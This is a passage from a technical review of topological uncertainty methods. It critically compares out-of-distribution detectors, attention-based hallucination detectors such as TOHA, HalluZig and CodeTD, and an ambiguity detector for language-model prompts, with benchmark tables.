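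The image classifier was a small network from a TensorFlow tutorial, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images were clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST), street-view house numbers (SVHN), textures (DTD) and two kinds of random pixels. The last column of the table is 100 minus the confidence score, which is the score a detector would get by treating high confidence as the warning sign.

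| Unfamiliar images | Low confidence | Topological Uncertainty | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 86.4 | 45.1 |
| MNIST | 58.3 | 94.7 | 41.7 |
| SVHN | 27.6 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| DTD | 32.6 | 57.3 | 67.4 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 | 68.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 | 72.8 |

Topological Uncertainty beats low confidence on every row, but low confidence is a very weak baseline here. Its AUC of 27.6 on SVHN is far worse than guessing, so the network was usually more confident about house numbers than about its own training classes. Confidence was still informative, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed. Using high confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar input would beat Topological Uncertainty on both SVHN and DTD, and would score above 98 on three of the four molecule tests.

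Making that switch would require already having examples of the unfamiliar images, and it would make the detector worse on MNIST. The comparison therefore shows that low confidence was useless as a warning sign for this network, but not that the topology contained information missing from the output.

The baseline numbers may also be wrong. The familiar images appear to come from the training set, where a network is usually most confident, and that should have helped the baseline. In another test, which used Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images for a network trained on MNIST, the paper reports that the confidence baseline had a false-positive rate of 0% at a true-positive rate of 95%, and an AUC of 64. These figures can't both be right, because those rates guarantee an AUC of at least 95.

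Using training images as the familiar examples causes a problem for Topological Uncertainty as well. New photographs of the same ten classes might also score higher than the training images, and the detector would then raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. A test with held-out CIFAR-10 images would show whether this happens.

### Comparison with stronger detectors

Softmax confidence does much better on a standard network. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) compares detectors on ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, with held-out CIFAR-10 images as the familiar examples. Softmax confidence gets 92.6 on MNIST, 91.5 on SVHN and 89.9 on textures. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports similar figures, 92.4 on SVHN and 90.1 on textures. The tutorial network's 27.6 on SVHN is therefore weak evidence about softmax confidence in general.

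| Detector | Network | MNIST | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Tutorial network | 58.3 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| Topological Uncertainty | Tutorial network | 94.7 | 65.8 | 57.3 |
| Softmax confidence | ResNet-18 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Neuron activation coverage | ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 |

The two halves of the table use different networks and test set-ups, so we can't use them to rank the detectors. Topological Uncertainty might do far better on a ResNet-18, but it would have to beat plain confidence, which scores about 90 there and is already available with every prediction. Of the 20 other existing detectors in the same comparison, 13 average below plain confidence across four sets of unfamiliar images.

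Neuron activation coverage, the method in the last row, uses similar information to Topological Uncertainty. It weights each neuron by its influence on the output, records how often the training data put the neuron into each range of values, and flags inputs that push neurons into rarely visited ranges. Both methods can use several layers and need no retraining, but neuron activation coverage tracks individual neurons and builds no graph.

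A high score on MNIST alone is also weak evidence. A multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector scores 99.2 on MNIST in *Neuron Activation Coverage* but only 66.6 on SVHN, much like the drop in Topological Uncertainty. MNIST digits are pale shapes on a black background, so simple image statistics may be enough to distinguish them from colour photographs.

The ordinary Mahalanobis detector is the non-topological method most similar to Topological Uncertainty, since both measure distance from class averages. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the method as averaging the hidden states just before the output layer for each class, then measuring how far a new input lies from the nearest average, allowing for how the coordinates vary together in the training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this detector scored 99.97 on textures with a large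 vision transformer pretrained on the ImageNet-21k image collection. Plain confidence scored 99.59 on the same network, so the choice of network probably mattered more than the detector.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves the detector by first rescaling every hidden state to length 1, which discards the size of the activations. In tests with ImageNet classifiers, it was the best method in 30 of 44 cases, and its average false-positive rate was 7 percentage points below that of the previous best method. Topological Uncertainty does not rescale the activations, and in the worked example, changing only their size raised the score from 0.41 to 3.44.

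The size of activations can also be a better signal than their topology. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) uses loops in clouds of activations to study how wrong training labels affect a network. Averaged over five training set-ups, the mean length of the activation vectors tracked the share of wrong labels more closely than raw persistence did. Some differences in persistence remained after the analysis controlled for scale, so the topology wasn't redundant. A similar control for Topological Uncertainty would be easy to run by dividing each list of tree strengths by its sum before comparing it with the class average, then measuring how much detection performance remains.

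*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a natural benchmark for such a test because it trains the same networks in the same way for every detector. It reports separate scores for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and those that are very different from it. *Neuron Activation Coverage* takes its figures for 21 existing detectors from OpenOOD's implementations, but those detectors do not include Topological Uncertainty.

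### An extension to Bayesian networks

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapt the score to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each input, they draw 30 sets of weights and compute the sorted tree strengths for each set. The score is the variance of these lists, averaged over layers, with no comparison to the training average. An input scores high if its activation pattern changes a lot from one set of weights to another.

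They then use a permutation test to compare whole datasets. They measure the difference in scores between two sets of images, shuffle the images between the sets many times, and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much as the original ones. The networks were small and fully connected, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and all the images were greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels.

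All nine mismatched pairs of datasets in the paper's results table have p-values below 0.05. The paper's text describes one of them, CIFAR-10 images shown to an SVHN network, as a failure, even though its p-value in the table is 0.026. Fashion-MNIST compared with itself had a p-value of 0.053, which is nearly a false alarm.

With enough images, a permutation test can detect a tiny difference between two distributions that overlap almost completely, so small p-values don't mean that the score can classify a single image. Yeh and Yang report no AUC and no comparison with another detector, so their results can't show whether the Bayesian version improves on the original.

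Activation size is a problem here too. Doubling the pixel values quadruples the variance at the first layer. To simulate a gradual shift, the researchers added noise with a positive mean to Fashion-MNIST images, and the test detected the shift more often as they increased the mean. But increasing the mean also makes the images brighter, so the average pixel value would have revealed the same change.

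They also prove that similar input distributions produce similar distributions of scores. This supports the scores' stability, but the theorem doesn't show that different inputs produce different scores, which a detector needs.

One of their reasons for using only connected components is mistaken. They write that a graph between two layers cannot contain a loop, but the four edges in the worked example above form one. The graph between two layers of 64 neurons has 3,969 independent loops, and both versions of the score ignore them. Lacombe and colleagues left loops out deliberately, which makes the distances much easier to compute.

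### Unfamiliar text

In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) compared topological features with ordinary hidden states. They used BERT, an early transformer with 144 attention heads, and treated political and entertainment news from HuffPost as the familiar text. For each head, they turned the attention map into distances between tokens, with stronger attention giving a shorter distance, and computed persistence entropy and two measures of bar length. For the ordinary hidden state, they used the final state of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. They applied the same two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the fifth-nearest familiar text, to both representations.

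The table gives the range of AUC over the two detectors, before and after fine-tuning BERT to classify the familiar news.

| Unfamiliar text | Attention topology | Hidden state, before fine-tuning | Hidden state, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0–95.8 | 68.0–79.9 | 77.1–81.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 52.1–57.2 | 87.5–89.7 | 94.7–94.9 |
| HuffPost business news | 52.7–57.0 | 58.0–63.8 | 88.4–88.5 |

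Topology clearly outperformed the hidden state on film reviews but performed close to chance on both kinds of news. Pollano and colleagues attribute this to what each representation captures. The reviews that topology flagged most confidently had odd structures, such as long runs of dots or a list of asterisks. The hidden state reflects subject matter, so it often confused film reviews with entertainment news. It performed well on the CNN/Daily Mail texts but poorly on business news until the researchers fine-tuned BERT.

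Text length may account for part of the result, since the maximum entropy of the H0 bars rises with the number of tokens. The researchers note that the CNN/Daily Mail texts, which topology failed to detect, resemble the familiar texts in both length and sentence structure. They did not test length on its own. Topology missed changes of subject, which matters for a monitoring system because such changes are a common way for a text classifier to end up outside its training data.

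### Predicting which answers are wrong

Most of these tests concern unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong predictions. Lacombe and colleagues came closer to testing for errors. They gradually corrupted 1,000 MNIST test images by switching up to 500 of the 784 pixels in each. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell and Topological Uncertainty rose, while the network's confidence stayed near 1. When they blurred the images instead, confidence fell with accuracy, so the advantage of Topological Uncertainty over confidence depends on the type of corruption.

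This evidence is about batches of images. A company could use the average score to notice that today's images differ from last month's, but the experiment doesn't show whether the images the network gets wrong have higher scores than other equally corrupted images. The researchers say that the link between their score and accuracy isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the data.

They also used the score to choose between networks. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of MNIST digits, and gave them unlabelled images of an unknown pair. The five networks with the lowest Topological Uncertainty were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence instead gave a gap of 6.6 points, and perfect selection would give a gap of about 50.

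Kostenok and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) study individual errors through selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 sentences correctly. Rejecting 15 sentences at random leaves its accuracy at about 85%, while rejecting the 15 errors raises it to 100%. An accuracy–rejection curve plots accuracy on the remaining cases as the share of rejections grows. The area under the curve measures how well a confidence score ranks errors to be rejected before correct predictions.

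The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT on four tasks. Three were to judge whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable, in English, Italian or Russian, and the fourth was to identify whether a person or the language model GPT-2 wrote a text. The models' accuracy ranged from 76% to 87%. A separate model, the Score Predictor, then estimated confidence from features of the 144 attention maps.

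Three groups of features each describe a single attention map: graph statistics such as the number of edges and loops, barcode summaries such as total length and entropy, and measures of simple patterns such as attention to the previous token or to punctuation. They build on *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021), which found that such features capture the surface and structure of a text but not its meaning. Kostenok and colleagues added cross-barcodes, which measure how much the connections in two attention maps differ.

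The five baselines were much stronger than those in the original work on Topological Uncertainty. They included softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance, a predictor that uses the model's embeddings, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows the area under the accuracy–rejection curve.

| Method | English | Italian | Russian | Generated text |
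|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
| Best of the five baselines | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Topology without cross-barcodes | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| Topology with cross-barcodes | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect ordering | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

With cross-barcodes, which compare attention maps with each other, the topological method gave the best result on all four tasks, by about 17% in English and 3% on generated text. Without them, it was slightly ahead of the best baseline in English, level with it in Italian and Russian, and behind it on generated text. Barcodes of single attention maps therefore added little or nothing beyond established methods.

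That improvement depended on careful selection of cross-barcodes, and Kostenok and colleagues kept at most five per task. They give English results for 36 pairs of maps, and by my count only nine pairs beat the 0.087 that the topological features scored without any cross-barcode.

The best pair reached 0.096. If the researchers picked the pairs on the same sentences they used for the final comparison, part of the gain is luck. The English test set has only 527 sentences, and the model got about 79 wrong, so moving a few errors up or down the ranking could change the result noticeably.

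The choice of heads also mattered. In English, averaging the single-map features over all heads and layers gave 0.079, below the best baseline, while selecting the most useful ones gave 0.087. Features from the last layer were generally the most informative. Anyone applying the method to a new model would probably have to repeat this selection, which requires labelled data.

Some newer selective prediction methods use attention without topology. *UAT-LITE* (2026) estimates a model's epistemic uncertainty and uses it to adjust the attention weights while the model runs, without retraining. It reports better selective prediction and calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) on three English tasks: recognising unanswerable questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying sentiment. Kostenok and colleagues used none of these tasks, so the published results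 can't show which approach is better at finding a classifier's errors.

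## Can attention topology detect hallucinated answers?

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes two main types of hallucination. Factuality errors conflict with facts about the world, while faithfulness errors depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the logic of the answer. For example, a model makes a factuality error if it has no document to consult and names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. It makes a faithfulness error if it summarises an article and includes a date the article doesn't give, even if the date is correct.

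Three topological detectors, TOHA, HalluZig and CodeTD, look for such errors in attention maps rather than hidden states. Attention maps govern how hidden states exchange information, but they do not contain the information itself. The answers "Riyadh" and "Jeddah" could have almost the same attention maps and quite different hidden states, so success with attention maps is not evidence about the shape of the hidden states.

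### How TOHA measures attachment to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) presents TOHA, a hallucination detector designed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives relevant documents along with the question. The researchers expect the tokens of a well-supported answer to draw strongly on the prompt, which contains those documents.

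One method turns each attention head's map into a graph whose vertices are the prompt and response tokens. If a token gives an earlier token an attention weight of w, the distance between them is 1 − w, so strong attention makes two tokens close. The method then sets every distance between prompt tokens to zero, which joins the prompt into one piece, and computes the H0 barcode. The sum of the bar lengths is the smallest total length of links needed to attach every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of response tokens gives a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the response is weakly attached to the prompt.

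Suppose the prompt has two tokens, P1 and P2, and the response has two, R1 and R2. Each row of the table shows how one response token divides its attention.

| | P1 | P2 | R1 | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | – | 0.1 |
| R2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

P1 and P2 start as one piece. R1 joins them at 0.3, its distance from P1, and R2 joins R1 at 0.4. The bars have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35.

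Now suppose R1 puts 0.7 of its attention on itself, 0.2 on P1 and 0.1 on P2, while R2 stays the same. R2 still joins R1 at 0.4, but the pair now joins the prompt at 0.8, so the score rises to (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6.

R2 gives the prompt only 0.2 of its attention in both cases, yet it counts as well attached in the first case because R1 is. The score can also rise when total attention to the prompt stays the same. If R1 gave 0.45 to each prompt token and 0.1 to itself, its total attention to the prompt would still be 0.9, but its shortest link would grow from 0.3 to 0.55 and the score would rise to 0.475. A good summary may need to draw on many parts of an article at once, and the score penalises spreading attention in this way.

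### Why a few heads are enough

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and TOHA uses at most ten of them. To choose them, Bazarova and colleagues use a small sample of answers labelled as hallucinated or grounded (supported by the source). They rank the heads by how much higher each head's average score is for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones. They then try using the top head, the top two, and so on up to ten, averaging the scores across heads, and keep the number that gives the highest AUROC on the labelled sample. A new answer's score is the average over the chosen heads.

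Using at most ten attention heads saves computation, and a single head already performs well. A few heads are enough because the same ones are useful on different datasets. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from grounded answers on all three datasets compared.

Many of the chosen heads are also among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token pattern and helps the model repeat what followed it. When it finds no match, it usually attends to the first token of the text. The researchers found that tokens in hallucinated answers often attended strongly to this first token.

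That pattern shows a weakness in the score. If the first token counts as part of the prompt, a link to it counts as attachment, even though that token contains no evidence for the answer. A response token that gave the first token 0.9 of its attention would have a distance of only 0.1. The higher scores for hallucinated answers must then come from fallback links that are weaker than the links made by successful copying.

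Copying heads can be identified without labelled hallucinations, so the researchers also tested a version that averages the top four. On Llama-2-7B it scored 0.89 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 0.62 on MS MARCO, which requires long answers. Heads chosen with labels scored 0.90 and 0.65. On Mistral-7B the labels helped much more, raising the score from 0.77 to 0.89 on CoQA and from 0.66 to 0.76 on MS MARCO.

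### TOHA's results

The main tests cover five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Besides CoQA and MS MARCO, they use SQuAD (reading comprehension), CNN/DM (news summaries, with some recent news added) and XSum (one-sentence summaries). Each cell below gives TOHA's AUROC, then the AUROC of the best of eight baselines for that model and dataset.

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
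|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.69 |

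TOHA beats every baseline in 12 of 21 comparisons, ties with the best in three and loses in six. This is a good record because the strongest baseline varies between comparisons, and a user would have to pick one in advance. TOHA loses only to SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other answers sampled from the same model, and to maximum entropy, which uses the model's uncertainty about the next token. TOHA does best on the question-answering datasets and is close to chance on news summaries.

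SelfCheckGPT had only one extra answer to compare in these tests. With 20 extra answers, it reached 0.95 on CoQA and 0.75 on XSum for Llama-3.1-8B, well above TOHA's 0.84 and 0.65. But in a timing test on 16 examples, TOHA ran about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT did with one extra answer. TOHA also needs few labelled examples. The researchers used 100 to choose the heads and found little loss in performance with 50.

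Performance drops on one-word answers, where the response is a single vertex, and on long answers. Bazarova and colleagues attribute the drop on long answers to the small share of hallucinated tokens. The score averages over the whole response, so one invented date in a 200-token summary barely changes it.

The researchers report that heads chosen on one dataset transfer to others, with no significant loss in performance on CNN/DM and XSum. But Mistral-7B, the model used in this test, already had its lowest scores on those two datasets (0.60 and 0.66), so there was little performance to lose.

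The labels also affect what the scores mean. For CoQA and SQuAD, an answer counted as grounded if it exactly matched the reference, and as hallucinated if it overlapped little with any reference and GPT-4o confirmed the hallucination. These rules leave out many borderline answers, which probably makes detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. A correct answer recalled from training also counts as grounded, even if the model ignored the passage.

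For XSum, GPT-4o alone assigned the hallucination labels. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that language models used as judges tend to miss unsupported statements that are true and match what they learned in training. When the added information was counterfactual instead, they caught 88.1% of the errors. A judge with this bias would label some unsupported statements as grounded, and a detector that correctly flagged them would be marked wrong.

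Bazarova and colleagues acknowledge that the useful heads may differ between architectures and that larger and proprietary models need separate tests. They also warn that an attacker could write prompts that change the attention patterns, and they recommend using TOHA as a warning system with human review.

### HalluZig: loops across layers

TOHA measures each head separately and ignores loops. HalluZig uses the zigzag construction described earlier to follow loops from one layer to the next. Samaga and colleagues expect factual statements to produce loops that last through many layers, and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. A random forest trained on labelled examples then classifies each answer using a summary of its loop lifetimes.

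The experiments can't confirm that explanation. To reduce noise, the researchers discard every loop that lasts fewer than five layers, so the classifier never receives the shortest-lived loops. The classifier could also succeed by using other differences in the number or timing of loops, including those due to response length, which is not among the baselines.

The main results come from the best of several random seeds, and an appendix gives the average over five seeds. The table shows both the best and average results for persistence images, which usually performed best of the three loop summaries. Humans labelled FAVA, which contains encyclopedia-style passages. GPT-4o-mini labelled NQ-Open (real search queries) and TruthfulQA (questions built around misconceptions).

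| Dataset | Model | HalluZig, best seed | HalluZig, average | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.717 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 |

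HalluZig's average is still clearly ahead of the baselines on FAVA and TruthfulQA, but it falls below them on NQ-Open for both models. The strongest baselines on NQ-Open use the eigenvalues of matrices derived from the attention maps, which summarise the overall pattern of connections without using homology.

The test sets are small. The rates reported for FAVA are consistent with a test set of 92 passages, apparently including 56 hallucinated ones. For TruthfulQA, Samaga and colleagues report 711 examples of one class and 91 of the other, so a held-out fifth would contain only about 18 examples of the rarer class. A few lucky classifications could change the AUROC noticeably, which is another reason to prefer the averages to the best runs.

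On human-labelled summaries, persistence images scored 0.73 with attention maps from Llama-2-7B, which the researchers treat as the model that wrote the summaries. When Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B processed the same summaries, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. The only baseline, a simpler attention score, reached 0.54 to 0.60.

A classifier can also transfer between models. One trained on FAVA features from Vicuna-7B beat the attention-score baseline on Llama-3-8B by 3%, and one trained on features from Llama-3-8B beat it on Vicuna-7B by 7%. Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned Llama model, so both tests were between closely related models.

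The researchers also tried using only the first part of the network. With the first 70% of the layers, about 22 of 32, the F1 score reached over 98% of its final value. They suggest that the signs of a hallucination form in the middle layers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because labelling every passage in the FAVA test set as hallucinated would already give an F1 of about 0.76, compared with roughly 0.82 for the best full-depth runs. The analysis also uses the finished text, so detecting a hallucination at an earlier layer would not stop the model from writing it.

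Samaga and colleagues concede that HalluZig cannot detect failures confined to the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately and store much of its factual knowledge. They did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters.

### CodeTD: checking programs before running them

Deciding whether a statement is a hallucination can take judgement, but tests can settle whether a program works. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) calls generated code a hallucination if it fails the functional tests for its task. This broad definition includes ordinary programming mistakes. About 78% of the failures are logical errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing.

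CodeTD applies TOHA's score to each head and adds five more features. One reverses the roles of prompt and response by treating the generated code as one piece and measuring how the prompt tokens attach to it. In the worked example, suppose P2 gives P1 an attention weight of 0.5. P1 joins the response at a distance of 0.3 and P2 joins P1 at a distance of 0.5, so the reversed score is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. This score can rise when the code makes little use of part of the task description.

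Two more features measure loops, one in each direction. If the prompt tokens are already joined, a loop appears when a chain of generated tokens connects two of them by a second route, and it lasts until closer connections fill it in. The last two features are the average attention that prompt tokens and generated tokens give to themselves.

TOHA selects a few heads and averages their scores, whereas CodeTD uses all the heads. It lets XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, learn which features matter. A model with 1,024 heads yields 6,144 features, but the researchers later found that about 5% of these features were enough.

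The tests cover five programming languages and ten code models with up to 34 billion parameters. The table gives CodeTD's AUROC, followed by the best baseline's, for five mid-sized models on three sets of Python tasks.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.864 / 0.817 | 0.812 / 0.776 | 0.692 / 0.676 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.825 / 0.806 | 0.814 / 0.793 | 0.837 / 0.853 |
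| CodeLlama-7B | 0.856 / 0.833 | 0.834 / 0.797 | 0.750 / 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.816 / 0.784 | 0.809 / 0.768 | 0.700 / 0.703 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 0.793 / 0.767 | 0.807 / 0.795 | 0.684 / 0.684 |

No task appears in both training and test data, and the baselines include prompt length, program length and the average probability of the generated tokens. The strongest competitors were methods based on the attention matrices, mostly their eigenvalues. They scored slightly higher in two comparisons and tied in one, all on BigCodeBench, whose tasks are the most practical. One of them also scored higher on HumanEval, 0.811 to 0.781, when CodeLlama-7B always generated the most likely next token.

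CodeTD beat TOHA in all 12 comparisons on these tasks, but TOHA was designed for a different problem and uses far fewer labels. Much of CodeTD's performance comes from its simplest features, the self-attention averages. Voronkova and colleagues tested these averages without any topology on six models and two sets of tasks. By my calculation, adding the topological features raised the AUROC by only 0.019 on average, with changes ranging from −0.009 to +0.058. For the four models that appear in both tables, the self-attention averages alone beat the best baseline in seven of eight cases.

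CodeTD must be trained on programs with known test results. With 20% of the training tasks, it kept about 90% of the AUROC it reached with all of them on HumanEval and MBPP. This percentage understates the loss, because guessing already scores 0.5. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.740, a loss of about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

CodeTD beat the other methods in eight of ten transfers between task sets. But its Magicoder classifier trained on MBPP scored only 0.569 on HumanEval, while average token probability scored 0.698.

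Computing the features for every attention head raised the average time per HumanEval task from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds with CodeLlama-7B. Using fewer heads would reduce the time. CodeTD computes its features during generation, so it doesn't need to store the attention maps. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) instead trains a neural network on the graphs, and Voronkova and colleagues estimate that storing every map for their HumanEval programs would take 578 to 996 gigabytes.

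CodeTD can also help choose between several attempts at a task. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 39.1% of HumanEval tasks with a randomly chosen attempt and 56.7% with the attempt that CodeTD rated highest. Magicoder, which was already more accurate, improved only from 72.5% to 74.3%.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, was better than CodeTD at judging DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP programs, with an AUROC of 0.899 compared with 0.812. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.932, so CodeTD's features added information beyond R1's judgments. R1 dates from early 2025, and today's models would probably score higher.

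The researchers attribute failures to weak attention to the prompt. As evidence, they report that masking half the prompt's tokens reduced CodeLlama-7B's success rate from 25.9% to 15.0%, while the share of programs with valid syntax barely changed. But masking also removes part of the task description, which would cause more failures however well the model attended to the rest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The paper also describes both high and low scores as signs of detachment. XGBoost learns the direction from the labels, so this inconsistency affects the explanation but not the accuracy.

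Voronkova and colleagues note that CodeTD evaluates a program as a whole and cannot locate the bug. They add that it does not identify all the root causes of errors, such as misleading patterns in the training data.

### Falsehoods without a source

TOHA's interpretation is most convincing when the prompt contains the evidence. If an article gives a date and the response tokens barely attend to the article, the model may well have invented the date it gives. The interpretation is weaker when the prompt includes no source. If someone asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia, the prompt contains neither "Riyadh" nor "Jeddah". Both answers can attach equally well to "capital" and "Saudi Arabia", so a model that learned the wrong city in training may produce it with the same attention pattern as a correct answer.

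Some evidence suggests that detectors in general do worse when no context is supplied. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares detectors when the context agrees with what the model learned in training, when it contradicts it, and when there is none. Its own detector, which is not topological, scored 0.938 with contradictory context and 0.693 without context, where it still ranked second.

A misleading source causes the opposite problem. *PRISM* (2026) shows attention maps for two kinds of conflict between a model's training and its prompt. Attention was diffuse when the model ignored correct evidence in favour of what it had learned. When a false statement in the prompt misled the model, attention concentrated on the wrong tokens. TOHA would probably catch the diffuse case, but a response that closely copies a false statement is strongly attached to the prompt, so it should get a low score even though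 it is wrong.

HalluZig's results on FAVA and TruthfulQA suggest that attention can carry some signal without a source. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, 2026) also found differences in attention on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. Instead of persistent homology, they used curvature, a graph measure that is low where information has to pass through a bottleneck. Hallucinated answers had more diffuse attention in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B their tokens attended more to themselves. A detector tuned to one pattern could therefore fail on another model.

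How well a detector works probably also depends on the cause of the error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors due to missing knowledge, wrong knowledge and distracting context, and argues that different detectors suit different failures. A model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over several answers, which an uncertainty estimate can measure, but a model that has learned a falsehood may not. The tests of TOHA and HalluZig group all hallucinations together, so their AUROCs don't show how many confident errors from wrong knowledge these methods catch.

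Attention topology can reveal errors even when the attention maps come from a model that did not write the text. HalluZig worked about as well when another model processed the summaries. CodeTD detected StarCoder2's errors with an AUROC of 0.825 using StarCoder2's own attention maps and 0.917 using Magicoder's. Magicoder's maps must reflect how it processes the finished code, and they cannot record StarCoder2's uncertainty while writing it. Successful detection therefore does not show that the model that wrote an answer represented it as wrong.

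## Can hidden-state topology show that a question is ambiguous?

A language model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, the models typically answered it more than 95% of the time. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

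Jiang and colleagues developed TIPS to look for signs of ambiguity in the hidden states of a question's tokens. It needs only the prompt, whereas the hallucination detectors also need an answer. Jiang and colleagues call a question "ill-posed" if it is ambiguous, leaves out a necessary detail or contains a contradiction.

### The questions and their labels

The first of two test sets is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. If a question had several answers, the annotators wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each one. For example, a question about who sings a certain song became one question about the group and another about its lead singer. TIPS treats the original as ambiguous and a rewritten version as clear, and it puts both in the training data or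 both in the test data.

Some of the labels are debatable. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that 8.5% of the questions in AmbigQA's development set have conflicting annotations. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different places, whereas "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are clear, so even a perfect ambiguity detector would get some questions in this test set marked wrong.

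The second test set is CLAMBER, which Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) assembled from several older datasets. It has eight classes of ill-posed question and one of well-posed questions.

| Type | Example | Source of the ill-posed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar entity | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." | Questions about invented entities |
| Contradiction | A sorting task whose examples fit two different rules | Artificial sorting tasks |
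| Word with several meanings | "Tell me about the source of Nile." | Lists of ambiguous names and words |
| Unclear reference | "When did he land on the moon?" | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns |
| Missing personal detail | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." | AmbigQA and a set of general instructions |
| Missing time | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | The same two datasets |
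| Missing place | "Tell me how to reach New York." | The same two datasets |
| Other missing detail | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" | The same two datasets |

### Seven numbers from one layer

TIPS reduces the barcode of a question's token states at one layer to seven numbers. Three of them describe the H0 bars, or spanning-tree edges:

- the mean finite lifetime, or average edge length;
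- the normalised entropy, which is highest when the edges are equally long;
- the top-five share, which is the fraction of the total length in the five longest edges.

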